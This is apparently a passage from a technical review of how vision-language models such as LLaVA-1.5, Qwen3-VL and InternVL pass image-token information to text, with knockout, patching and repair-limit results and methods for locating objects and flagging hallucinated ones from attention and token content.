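This result may arise because the image tokens barely change with depth, which would fit the finding that their long vectors resist early updates. Or the model may already have copied the relevant information into the text tokens, so the image tokens' later state hardly matters. Inserting tokens from a different image at the same layers would show which explanation is right at each depth.

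An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that captions depend on the image tokens through more layers than short answers do. They deleted all image tokens after a chosen layer. With early deletion, single-token answers held up fairly well, but captions got much worse unless the image tokens remained until late in the network. Each new word in a caption occupies a new position that needs image information, and that position can get it directly from the image tokens only in the layers before the deletion. LLaVA recovered most as the deletion moved deeper, and InternVL recovered least.

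### Blocking the final position's access to the object

To study how information moves from image to text, Neo and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the object's tokens. The table shows accuracy with blocking as a fraction of accuracy without it.

| Tokens the final position can't attend to | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
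|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one-token buffer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two-token buffer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All visual tokens except object and one-token buffer | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object had no effect in the first ten layers and the most effect in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that the final position extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. However, the last row of the table shows that when the final position could attend to the object and its buffer but not to the other 540 or so visual tokens, accuracy fell to 0.82, the same as when only the object was blocked.

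Two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct even when the final position could never attend to the object or its one-token buffer. Guessing from context explains few of them, because replacing the same tokens at the input had made 86.7 per cent of the correct answers wrong. If both tests began with 90 correct answers, 12 stayed correct after the replacement and 60 after attention was blocked. About 48 answers therefore seem to have depended on those tokens without the final position having to attend to them.

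The object information most likely passed through the other text positions. The model's reply began with "It is a", so the block applied only to "a". The words of the question, along with "It" and "is", come after the image, so they could attend to the object in every layer, and the final position could attend to them.

### Copying internal states to find the normal route

To find the route that a model normally uses, Salazar relied mainly on activation patching. For an image $x$, a second image $\tilde{x}$ with a different answer and the same question, patching a set of positions $P$ at layer $l$ gives

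$$h'_l(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_l(\tilde{x}_k) & \text{if } k \in P \\ h_l(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the later layers then run as usual. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_{\text{patch}}$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the second image's answer when it sees the first image, when it sees the second, and when it sees the first with the patch. The restoration score measures how far the patch moves the model from $p_1$ towards $p_2$:

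$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Suppose the second image shows a star, and the model gives "star" a probability of 0.02 for the first image and 0.92 for the second. A patch that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.47 scores 0.5. Salazar included only pairs where the model answered correctly for both images.

Salazar's main model was Qwen3-VL-4B. Given synthetic shapes or natural photographs, it had to name an object, say how two objects are arranged, or say where in the picture an object is, such as "left" or "top". In one experiment, at every layer, the image tokens came from one picture and the states of the text before the final position came from another. The table shows how often the answer matched the picture that the text states came from.

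| Question | Synthetic shapes (%) | Natural photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Say how two objects are arranged | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0.0 | 89.9 |

For naming, the final position took the object's identity directly from the image tokens and was not affected by the conflicting text states. For spatial relations, the information first passed into the question's words. Patching the image tokens one layer at a time stopped changing the answers to relation questions after the middle layers, but kept changing the answers to naming questions deep into the network. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed the same difference.

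Object identity therefore persists in the image tokens, in the sense that the answer still depends on them. But the patches covered every image token at once, so they don't show that the identity stays in the tokens over the object. The naming result for photographs also comes from only 61 pairs.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted the route for naming towards the text, although accuracy hardly changed. Rephrasing the question without adding options did not cause this shift.

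### Question words as a store of image information

The question's words hold a lot of information about the image, even when the model doesn't normally use them. Salazar replaced each image with random noise but copied in the text states from a run on the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B still named 81.9 per cent of the objects in natural photographs, and 91.7 per cent when the replacement was a black image. The final position could have got those names only from the text.

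This agrees with an earlier finding in *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2025). According to Salazar, the paper's knockouts showed that text tokens hold global information about the image that lets a model describe it. The question's tokens therefore hold more than the answer to the question, though a global description may be incomplete.

Knockout results can mislead because the text also holds a copy of the object's identity. Blocking the final position from attending to any image token changed Qwen3-VL-4B's naming accuracy by 0.0 points on shapes and by +1.4 on photographs, although patching showed that the model normally takes the object's identity from those tokens. When they are blocked, the model can use the copy in the text. The answers that survived in Neo and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues may have observed the same backup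 in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). According to Salazar, their knockouts led them to conclude that information always passes through the question's words.

LLaVA-1.5, the main model in Neo and colleagues' work, fits Salazar's account less well. The table shows how much the knockout changed three models' accuracy, in percentage points, at naming synthetic shapes. All three answered every question correctly before the knockout.

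| Model | Image to final position blocked | Image to question words blocked | Question words to final position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

After the second knockout, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image. The final position could still attend to every image token, but this wasn't enough for the model to name a shape. Salazar nevertheless says LLaVA-1.5's patching results follow the same overall pattern as Qwen's, in which naming uses the direct route.

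The final position in LLaVA-1.5 may take the object's identity from the image, but only when the question's words have attended to the image too. Blocking every layer may also push the question's words into states that never occurred in training. Whatever the reason, the claim that LLaVA-1.5 names objects by a direct route is less secure than the same claim for Qwen3-VL. The route through the text seems to matter more in LLaVA-1.5 than Neo and colleagues' knockout of a single position suggests.

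### A wider knockout

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of these routes by stopping all positions after the image from attending to the object's tokens, so the question's words couldn't pass the information on. A figure caption in the paper instead describes a block between image tokens, but the method section and the appendix describe the block on later positions.

They blocked groups of four layers at a time and measured the effect on naming and bounding boxes. In the two LLaVA-1.5 models, blocking early to middle layers reduced performance the most, and blocking late layers had little effect. In InternVL-3.5, blocking middle to late layers caused the largest drop. Blocking a single layer left naming largely stable in all three models, so the models appear to gather object information over several layers.

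LLaVA apparently stops depending on the object's tokens at an earlier layer in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment than in Neo and colleagues', where the middle to late layers mattered most. One possible reason is that Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave the models a list of categories to choose from. In Salazar's experiments, listing the options moved naming towards the text route. If information about the object's identity moves to the question's words in early layers, attention from the final position to the object matters less in later layers. The two knockouts also blocked different connections, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

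### Which attention heads carry the object

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. To find the heads that matter, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 images and made a copy of each with the object inpainted away. They ran the model on both and copied one head's activations at the prompt positions from the run with the object into the run without it. Their measure was the mediation fraction:

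$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The base run lacks the object and the source run includes it. If perplexity is 5 without the object, 1.5 with it and 4 after patching one head, the patch closes about 29 per cent of the gap (1 / 3.5).

Only a few heads had a large effect. For both naming and boxes, most of them were in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. Many heads in InternVL had negative scores, which means copying them made the correct answer less likely.

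Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the main heads for naming and for boxes as largely distinct. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the tasks shared two in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But of the top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 15 in the 13B version and 18 in InternVL. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 50 from the 7B model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three.

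The researchers also set the heads that matter most for naming to zero, which damaged the boxes substantially. Zeroing an equal number of unimportant heads did little. The researchers conclude that the model first identifies an object and then works out its extent. The result shows that boxes depend on heads that also matter for naming, but it doesn't establish the order. Those heads may carry the object's content to the text, where the model uses it for both tasks at once.

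### The layer where repair stops working

The most detailed measurements of when image tokens stop mattering are in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly for a clean photograph but wrongly after blur, noise or darkening. They ran the model on the degraded photograph, replaced chosen token states with those from the clean one, and counted the repair as successful if the correct answer returned. This is the same patching operation as Salazar's, with the clean photograph as the source.

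To find out how long repair remains possible, the researchers restored all the image tokens at one layer of the language model at a time. If $R_{\text{img}}(l)$ is the share of answers that return when the restoration happens at layer $l$, and $R_{\text{img}}(\text{in})$ is the share when it happens at the input to the network that feeds the language model, the repair limit is

$$\ell^{*} = \min\left\{ l : \frac{R_{\text{img}}(l)}{R_{\text{img}}(\text{in})} < 0.5 \right\}$$

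They estimated fractional values by interpolating linearly between the layers they tested. Restoring everything after the image, including the final position, gave a second curve, which rises as the first one falls. The second column of numbers in the table is the depth at which restoring the text reached half its full effect.

| Model | Layers in language model | Text restoration reaches half | Repair limit | Repair limit as share of depth |
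|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3 8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 55% |

Between the two layers in each row, restoring either the image or the text is usually enough to bring back the answer, so both hold the information that decides it. After the repair limit, the text positions already hold that information, and restoring the image tokens rarely changes the answer. At the deepest layer tested, restoring the image tokens brought back 0 to 2 per cent of the answers, compared with 99 to 100 per cent for the text.

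As Bhutani and colleagues point out, the text curve isn't separate evidence. Everything before the image is identical in both runs, so restoring clean text in the degraded run produces the same combination of states as putting degraded image tokens into the clean run.

An independent check started from clean photographs and replaced the image tokens with those of a plain grey image. In LLaVA-1.5, about half of the answers that depended on the image survived when the replacement was made at layer 9.3, close to the repair limit. Blocking the text from attending to the image from a given layer onwards put this halfway point at layer 10.1. The grey-image test also predicted the repair limit of a model left out of the fitting with an average error of 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 layers when assuming the same relative depth for every model.

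The repair limit is later in InternVL-3.5 than in LLaVA-1.5, the same order as in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' knockouts and head measurements. However, all these experiments limited the model's answers in some way. Listing the options moves naming towards the text, so a free answer to "What is on the bench?" might depend on the image tokens until later layers. Neo and colleagues' result for layers 15 to 24 suggests this for LLaVA-1.5, though their test covered only 100 questions. Bhutani and colleagues didn't test open-ended answers.

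The limit also depends on the questions in at least one model. Gemma 4's limit was 26.4 on MMBench, the benchmark in the table, and 22.4 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. In the other six models, the limit differed by at most 1.5 layers between the two benchmarks. The kind of damage had little effect, changing the limit by at most 1.4 layers between blur, noise and darkness in any one model.

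### Information that remains after its use

Image tokens still hold information about the answer after the repair limit. Bhutani and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer from the average image token and, separately, from the final position. They tested the probes at the deepest layer where they had tried restoration. In five models, restoring the image tokens there repaired only 0 to 1.2 per cent of the answers, but the probes on the average image token kept 79 to 89 per cent of their accuracy on clean photographs. The logit lens also remained informative.

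The probes show that information related to the answer remains in the image tokens long after the answer has stopped depending on them. A decoder that reads "dog" from the tokens covering a dog at layer 25 may therefore be detecting information that the model stopped using at layer 10. The probes averaged all the image tokens, so they don't show which ones held the information.

### A few tokens can be enough to repair an answer

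Bhutani and colleagues also asked how many image tokens they had to restore. They ranked the tokens by a score that approximates how much restoring each one would help:

$$r_i = \left(h_i^c - h_i^d\right) \cdot \nabla_{h_i^d} \log p(a_c \mid x_d, q)$$

The first factor is the difference between the token's clean state $h_i^c$ and its degraded state $h_i^d$. The second is the direction in which a small change to the token would most increase the probability of the clean photograph's answer $a_c$, given the degraded photograph $x_d$ and the question $q$. A token scores highly if restoring its clean state moves it in that direction.

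The table shows how many tokens they had to restore to recover half as many answers as restoring all the tokens did. The first two columns of numbers come from the image encoder, and the last two from the tokens that enter the language model.

| Model | Encoder, ranked | Encoder, random order | Language model input, ranked | Language model input, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.6 | 126.5 | 11.2 | 126.5 |
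| Qwen2-VL 7B | 12.2 | 150.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 13.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |

In all four models, 12 to 23 encoder tokens were enough, while random orders needed four to fifteen times as many. The last three models merge neighbouring patches before the language model, which probably explains much of their drop from the encoder to the input. The ranking isn't always the best available, since ranking by gradient size alone needed fewer tokens in the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5.

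The 16 highest-ranked tokens overlapped little with the 16 tokens that had the largest norms. A large overlap would have supported the idea that high-norm tokens summarise the image. The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both sets. The median was 0.03 to 0.10 across models, which means one to three of the 16 tokens were shared, slightly more than chance.

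The small numbers show that the information needed for repair is sparse, but they don't show that it lies over the relevant object. Bhutani and colleagues didn't compare the ranked tokens with object outlines. They drew the 16 highest-ranked tokens on four blurred photographs, and they say in the caption that these examples aren't evidence that the ranking consistently selects object boxes. Some of their questions are about the emotion of an image or the relationship between people, and those may have no single object to compare the tokens with.

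Even if the highest-ranked tokens did lie on the object, the encoder results would be hard to interpret spatially, because tokens restored inside the encoder keep exchanging information with all the others in its remaining layers. A clean token over the dog's head can therefore improve tokens elsewhere before the language model receives any of them. This mixing has finished by the language model's input, where restoring 11 of the 576 tokens was enough to recover half of the repairable answers in LLaVA-1.5. For questions about one object, measuring what share of those 11 tokens overlaps the object would test whether the information is local.

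## Locating objects from token content and attention

If the tokens over a dog hold readable information about the dog, software can use them to find the dog in the picture. It can do this without retraining the model by using either the words that each image token decodes to or the image tokens that the text tokens attend to. Either signal gives a map on the model's token grid, and a threshold turns the map into a mask or a box.

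### Marking the patches that decode to a word

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, built such a map with the logit lens. For an object word $o$, they gave the image token at position $i$ the score

$$c_o(i) = \max_{1 \le l \le L}\; \text{softmax}\left(W_U h_i^l\right)_o$$

which is the highest probability that any of the $L$ layers gives to the word at that position. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B name the object in a photograph, scored all 576 tokens for that name, enlarged the 24 by 24 grid to the size of the image and marked everything above a threshold as the object. The table compares the result with three other maps on ImageNet photographs that come with object outlines.

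| Map | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention inside CLIP | 69.8 | 45.2 |
| TextSpan (selected CLIP attention heads) | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| LLaVA's attention from the answer to the image | 67.3 | 39.3 |
| Token content in LLaVA | 76.2 | 54.3 |

Token content gave a much better map than LLaVA's own attention, but it beat TextSpan by less than a point of IoU, and TextSpan was slightly ahead on a third measure. TextSpan uses only CLIP, the same image encoder that LLaVA uses. The scores therefore support the view that object information can be read at the object's location, but they don't show that the language model's layers improve the map. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object, so they are a poor test of whether a method can tell neighbouring objects apart.

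Two later studies suggest that the choice of layer and vector matters. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) trained linear probes to segment images from the tokens at every stage. Segmentation got worse after the projector and recovered through the language model's layers, as correctly classified tokens helped correct misclassified neighbours. Tokens early in the sequence recovered less because of the causal mask, so a map from token content may be least reliable at the top of the image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the value vectors of image tokens, which attention copies to other positions, hold enough information for several perception tasks without further training.

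### Checking whether a mentioned object is there

The same scores can check a caption for objects that are not in the image. If the model mentions a fork but no image token gives "fork" a noticeable probability at any layer, the model probably made the fork up. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues used the highest value of $c_o(i)$ over all positions as the model's internal confidence in an object. On captions of 5,000 COCO images, they compared this confidence with the probability that the model gave the word when writing it.

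Using internal confidence to tell real objects from invented ones improved the AUC by 44.7 per cent in LLaVA and 50.1 per cent in InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model. These appear to be relative gains, like the paper's segmentation gain. If so, and if the older measure was no worse than guessing, the new AUC is at least 0.72 for LLaVA and 0.75 for InstructBLIP. The check is useful but far from reliable for any single object.

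The researchers also used the check to correct captions. They treated an object as invented if its confidence was below 0.1 in LLaVA or 0.2 in InstructBLIP, and then edited every image token $k$ that pointed in the direction of the object's text vector $t$:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component along $t$. For LLaVA, $\alpha$ was 3.5, which replaces the component with one 2.5 times as large in the opposite direction. The edit therefore adds evidence against the object as well as removing evidence for it.

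On 500 images, the number of invented objects fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA (23.8 per cent) and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7 per cent). The baseline is beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the best. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, produced fewer invented objects than beam search, with 532 in LLaVA and 512 in InstructBLIP. Against greedy decoding, the reductions are 17 and 18 per cent.

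In a separate test on objects LLaVA was known to have hallucinated, the edit removed 86 per cent of them from its captions but only 7 per cent of the real objects. Real objects evidently leave a stronger trace in the image tokens. But because the edit covers all 576 tokens, this result doesn't show which of them contain the trace.

The check is less reliable for names with several word-pieces because it scores the whole name by its most probable piece. For example, a patch over an ordinary dog could raise the confidence that the image contains a hot dog.

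### Where the words of an answer attend

Attention provides another way to locate objects. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested this in InternVL2-76B, which is far larger than most models in this literature. They collected 231 objects that the model normally mentioned when describing photographs but omitted when they blocked the generated words from attending to the image. For each object, they found the image token that received the most attention from the object's words, and counted a hit if that token lay on the object or within one token of it. A separate segmentation network supplied the object outlines.

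The hit rate was 9.7 per cent in the first ten layers, 50.5 per cent in layers 20 to 30 and 72.8 per cent in layers 30 to 40, then fell to between 25 and 34 per cent in the last forty layers. LLaVA-1.5 7B showed a similar trend. The words for an object therefore attend to its region mainly in the middle layers, and averaging over all layers would make the map less precise.

The selection of objects favours this result, because every object in the test needed direct attention to the image. The measure is also lenient, since a single peak anywhere on a sofa counts as a hit even though it gives little information about the sofa's outline.

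Kaduri and colleagues also tested whether highly attended tokens are the useful ones. They had the model describe each image, kept only the prompt and the 5 per cent of image tokens with the most attention in each layer, and asked it new yes/no questions. Average accuracy on ten tasks from the MME benchmark fell from 84.8 to 81.5 per cent. Accuracy on position questions fell further, from 80.0 to 68.3 per cent, perhaps because describing an image takes less information about layout than answering a question about left and right.

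### Choosing three heads

Averaging over attention heads blurs the map as much as averaging over layers. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for individual heads whose attention from the last text token falls on the object that the text describes. Their rule for choosing heads needs 1,000 image-phrase pairs from RefCOCO's training set, but no boxes or masks.

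The first criterion is the share of a head's attention that goes to the image. Kang and colleagues kept heads whose average share exceeded a threshold, 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and ignored the first two layers. The second criterion is whether the attention forms one compact region. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped touching patches into regions $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and computed the spatial entropy

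$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n)\log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m}|C_m|}$$

where $|C_n|$ is the number of patches in a region. One region gives zero. Two regions of 12 and 4 patches give 0.56, and four isolated patches give 1.39.

For each image, they listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy, then chose the three heads listed most often as the localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the top two are both in layer 14, within the range of layers where Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the heads with the largest causal effect on object naming and bounding boxes.

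The table gives scores on RefCOCO's validation set. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The mask score is total overlap divided by total union across the set, so large objects affect it most. Shikra and LISA were trained to output boxes and masks, and GroundVLP is an earlier method that needs no such training.

| Method | Correct boxes (%) | Mask score (%) |
|---|---|---|
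| Three heads, DeepSeek-VL 1.3B | 73.2 | 56.3 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 87.2 | 76.1 |
| Shikra 7B | 87.0 | – |
| LISA 7B | – | 74.1 |
| GroundVLP | 65.0 | – |

Three attention heads of an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 located objects about as well as models trained specifically for the task. Kang and colleagues call this ability innate, but also suggest that the model may have learned it from box coordinates in its training data.

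Their comparison with LLaVA's own answers is less convincing. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 7B to write box coordinates for RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer phrases, it got 2.9 per cent of the boxes right, against 82.3 per cent for the three heads. Fan and colleagues measured 54.0 per cent for the same model on RefCOCO, so the low score probably comes from a mismatch in the prompt or the coordinate format. The heads may still do better than the written boxes, but by much less than 79 points.

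Picking the three best-scoring heads separately for each image, instead of fixing them in advance, reduced correct boxes from 87.2 to 67.4 per cent in the 13B model. Part of the fall may come from heads that put all their image attention on one high-norm token, since that forms a single region and gets a perfect entropy of zero. Using five heads instead of three made the masks worse in all ten models.

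### From a question to a box and a mask

Suppose a user asks LLaVA-1.5 13B where the dog is in a 640 by 480 pixel photograph. The model pads the photograph to a square, then shrinks it to 336 by 336. The steps below follow Kang and colleagues, but the attention values are invented.

1. The software gives the model the photograph followed by the phrase "the dog." and records how much the final text token attends to each of the 576 image tokens in three heads: head 39 of layer 15, head 30 of layer 16 and head 2 of layer 7.
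2. It arranges each head's values as a 24 by 24 grid, smooths them so that each patch shares some of its value with its neighbours, and adds the three grids together.
3. It marks every patch above the mean. Say this marks 64 patches over the dog, in columns 3 to 10 and rows 12 to 19, and a separate spot of nine patches on the wall, around a high-norm token.
4. It keeps only the larger region and draws the smallest box around it. At 14 pixels per patch, the box runs from 42 to 154 horizontally and from 168 to 280 vertically.
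5. It scales the box up by 640/336 and subtracts the 80 pixels of padding at the top. In the original photograph, the box runs from 80 to 293 horizontally and from 240 to 453 vertically.
6. It passes the photograph and the box to SAM, a separate segmentation network, which returns a mask that follows the dog's outline.

If the dog actually spans 50 to 150 horizontally and 175 to 275 vertically in the 336-pixel image, the IoU is 10,000 / 12,544, or 0.80. This counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The mask may look much more precise than the box because SAM draws its fine edges from the pixels, not from the language model's tokens.

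These steps produce a box even if the photograph contains no dog, because some patches are always above the mean. The presence check can catch this error. If no image token gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.1 at any layer, the software should treat the box as unreliable. Neither paper tested the two methods together.

### High-norm tokens in the maps

High-norm tokens can appear in an attention map as bright spots on empty background. In the example above, the spot on the wall was discarded because it was smaller than the dog. If the dog had been small, the spot might have been kept instead.

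When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues applied their test-time register to LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the bright spots disappeared from its attention maps, averaged over all layers and heads. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model attended to the wrong place when asked about the man closest to the camera. They support the improvement in the language model's maps only with pictures, but they scored the image encoder's maps on the same kind of ImageNet segmentation test. The register raised the mean IoU of OpenCLIP's attention map from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0 to 74.2 per cent.

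Li, Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Region-Based Representations in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the effect inside vision-language models. They trained LLaVA-style models with three image encoders, with and without a step that rescales each patch vector by the typical size of its entries, so that high-norm tokens no longer exceed the rest in length. For questions in CV-Bench, they used object masks to find the image tokens that overlap the object in question, then added up the attention from the answer's tokens to those image tokens. The paper's supplement gives the following scores, which are apparently percentages.

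| Image encoder | Patches, original | Patches, rescaled | Regions from SAM 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.5 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| RADIOv2.5 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 16.2 |

Although the study's pictures show more localized attention after rescaling, the score clearly improved with only one of the three encoders, RADIOv2.5, which combines several others. It fell slightly with CLIP. Each setting was trained only once, so differences of half a point mean little. Rescaling may have a limited effect because it changes the length of a high-norm token without restoring the local content that the encoder overwrote.

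The last column comes from models in which each image token represents a region outlined by SAM 2, about 100 per image, instead of a square patch. These models attended more to the object, but the measure is biased towards them because it counts all the attention to any region that overlaps the object enough, including attention to the background in that region. The extra attention also did not reliably improve the answers. Without rescaling, using regions raised RADIOv2.5's attention score from 10.6 to 16.3, but its accuracy on CV-Bench fell from 56.9 to 56.0 per cent.

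### How the maps fail

The patch grid is too coarse to locate small objects precisely. A square object 10 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5's input, or about 19 pixels in a 640-pixel photograph, is smaller than one patch. If it lies entirely inside a patch, the tightest box the grid allows has an IoU of 0.51. If it straddles the corner where four patches meet, a box around all four has an IoU of 0.13. The resulting mask consists of one or a few whole squares, and smoothing makes it bigger.

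A picture with two dogs causes a different error. The patches over both decode to "dog", so a box around every marked patch takes in both animals and the gap between them. Kang and colleagues' method keeps only the largest region, which may be the wrong dog. In a related failure they show, LLaVA-1.5 13B was asked to find the third banana from the right, and the attention of a localization head covered both the third and the fourth. They also built a separate map for each noun in a caption. These maps can separate a dog from a chair but not one dog from another.

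Some models merge patches before the language model receives them, which makes the resulting map of objects less detailed or breaks its link to positions in the image. Each Gemma 3 token covers a 56-pixel square, so a 100-pixel dog spans only two or three tokens in each direction. Because InstructBLIP's mapping network doesn't preserve the layout of the patches, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues could check its captions for invented objects but tested segmentation only on LLaVA. Kang and colleagues say their method is less suited to models that pool image tokens, because software must first work out which part of the image each token came from.

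A model can also mention an object without attending to it. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked InternVL2-76B's generated words from attending to the image in every layer, the model still named many of the main objects, using image information that the prompt's tokens had already absorbed. It also invented details, such as describing a man's white cap as black. In an ordinary run, the attention map for an object inferred this way may be diffuse or peak on something related, but a box drawn from it will look as definite as any other. Low internal confidence is a better warning than the map, though it can't distinguish an invented object from a real one that the model guessed correctly.

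Rare objects can produce a weak attention map even when they are clearly visible. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which LLaVA-1.5 7B called a bollard a traffic light and attended only weakly to the bollard's region. Someone checking the answer against the map couldn't tell whether the model had missed the bollard or had recognized something there and named it wrongly.
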